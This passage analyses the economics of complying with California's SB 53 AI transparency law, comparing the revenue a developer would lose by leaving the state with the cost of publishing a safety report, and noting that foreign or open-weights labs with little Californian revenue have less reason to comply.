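Leaving California would cost a commercial developer much more than the maximum penalty for a single violation. Suppose a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns half of it in the United States, and Californians account for 12% of its American sales, about their share of the population. Leaving the state would cost it $30 million a year in revenue, thirty times that penalty. Publishing a transparency report would be far cheaper. If the company already had a model card, the extra work might take a few people a few weeks.

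A laboratory that earns little from Californians has less reason to comply. If Moonshot made $500,000 a year in California, it might rather block customers there than publish an assessment that upset its own government. Under the local-conduct reading of SB 53, leaving the market would also end most of its future duties, so California would lose a supplier and still have no safety report. A developer in Hangzhou that only gives its weights away has no Californian sales to lose.
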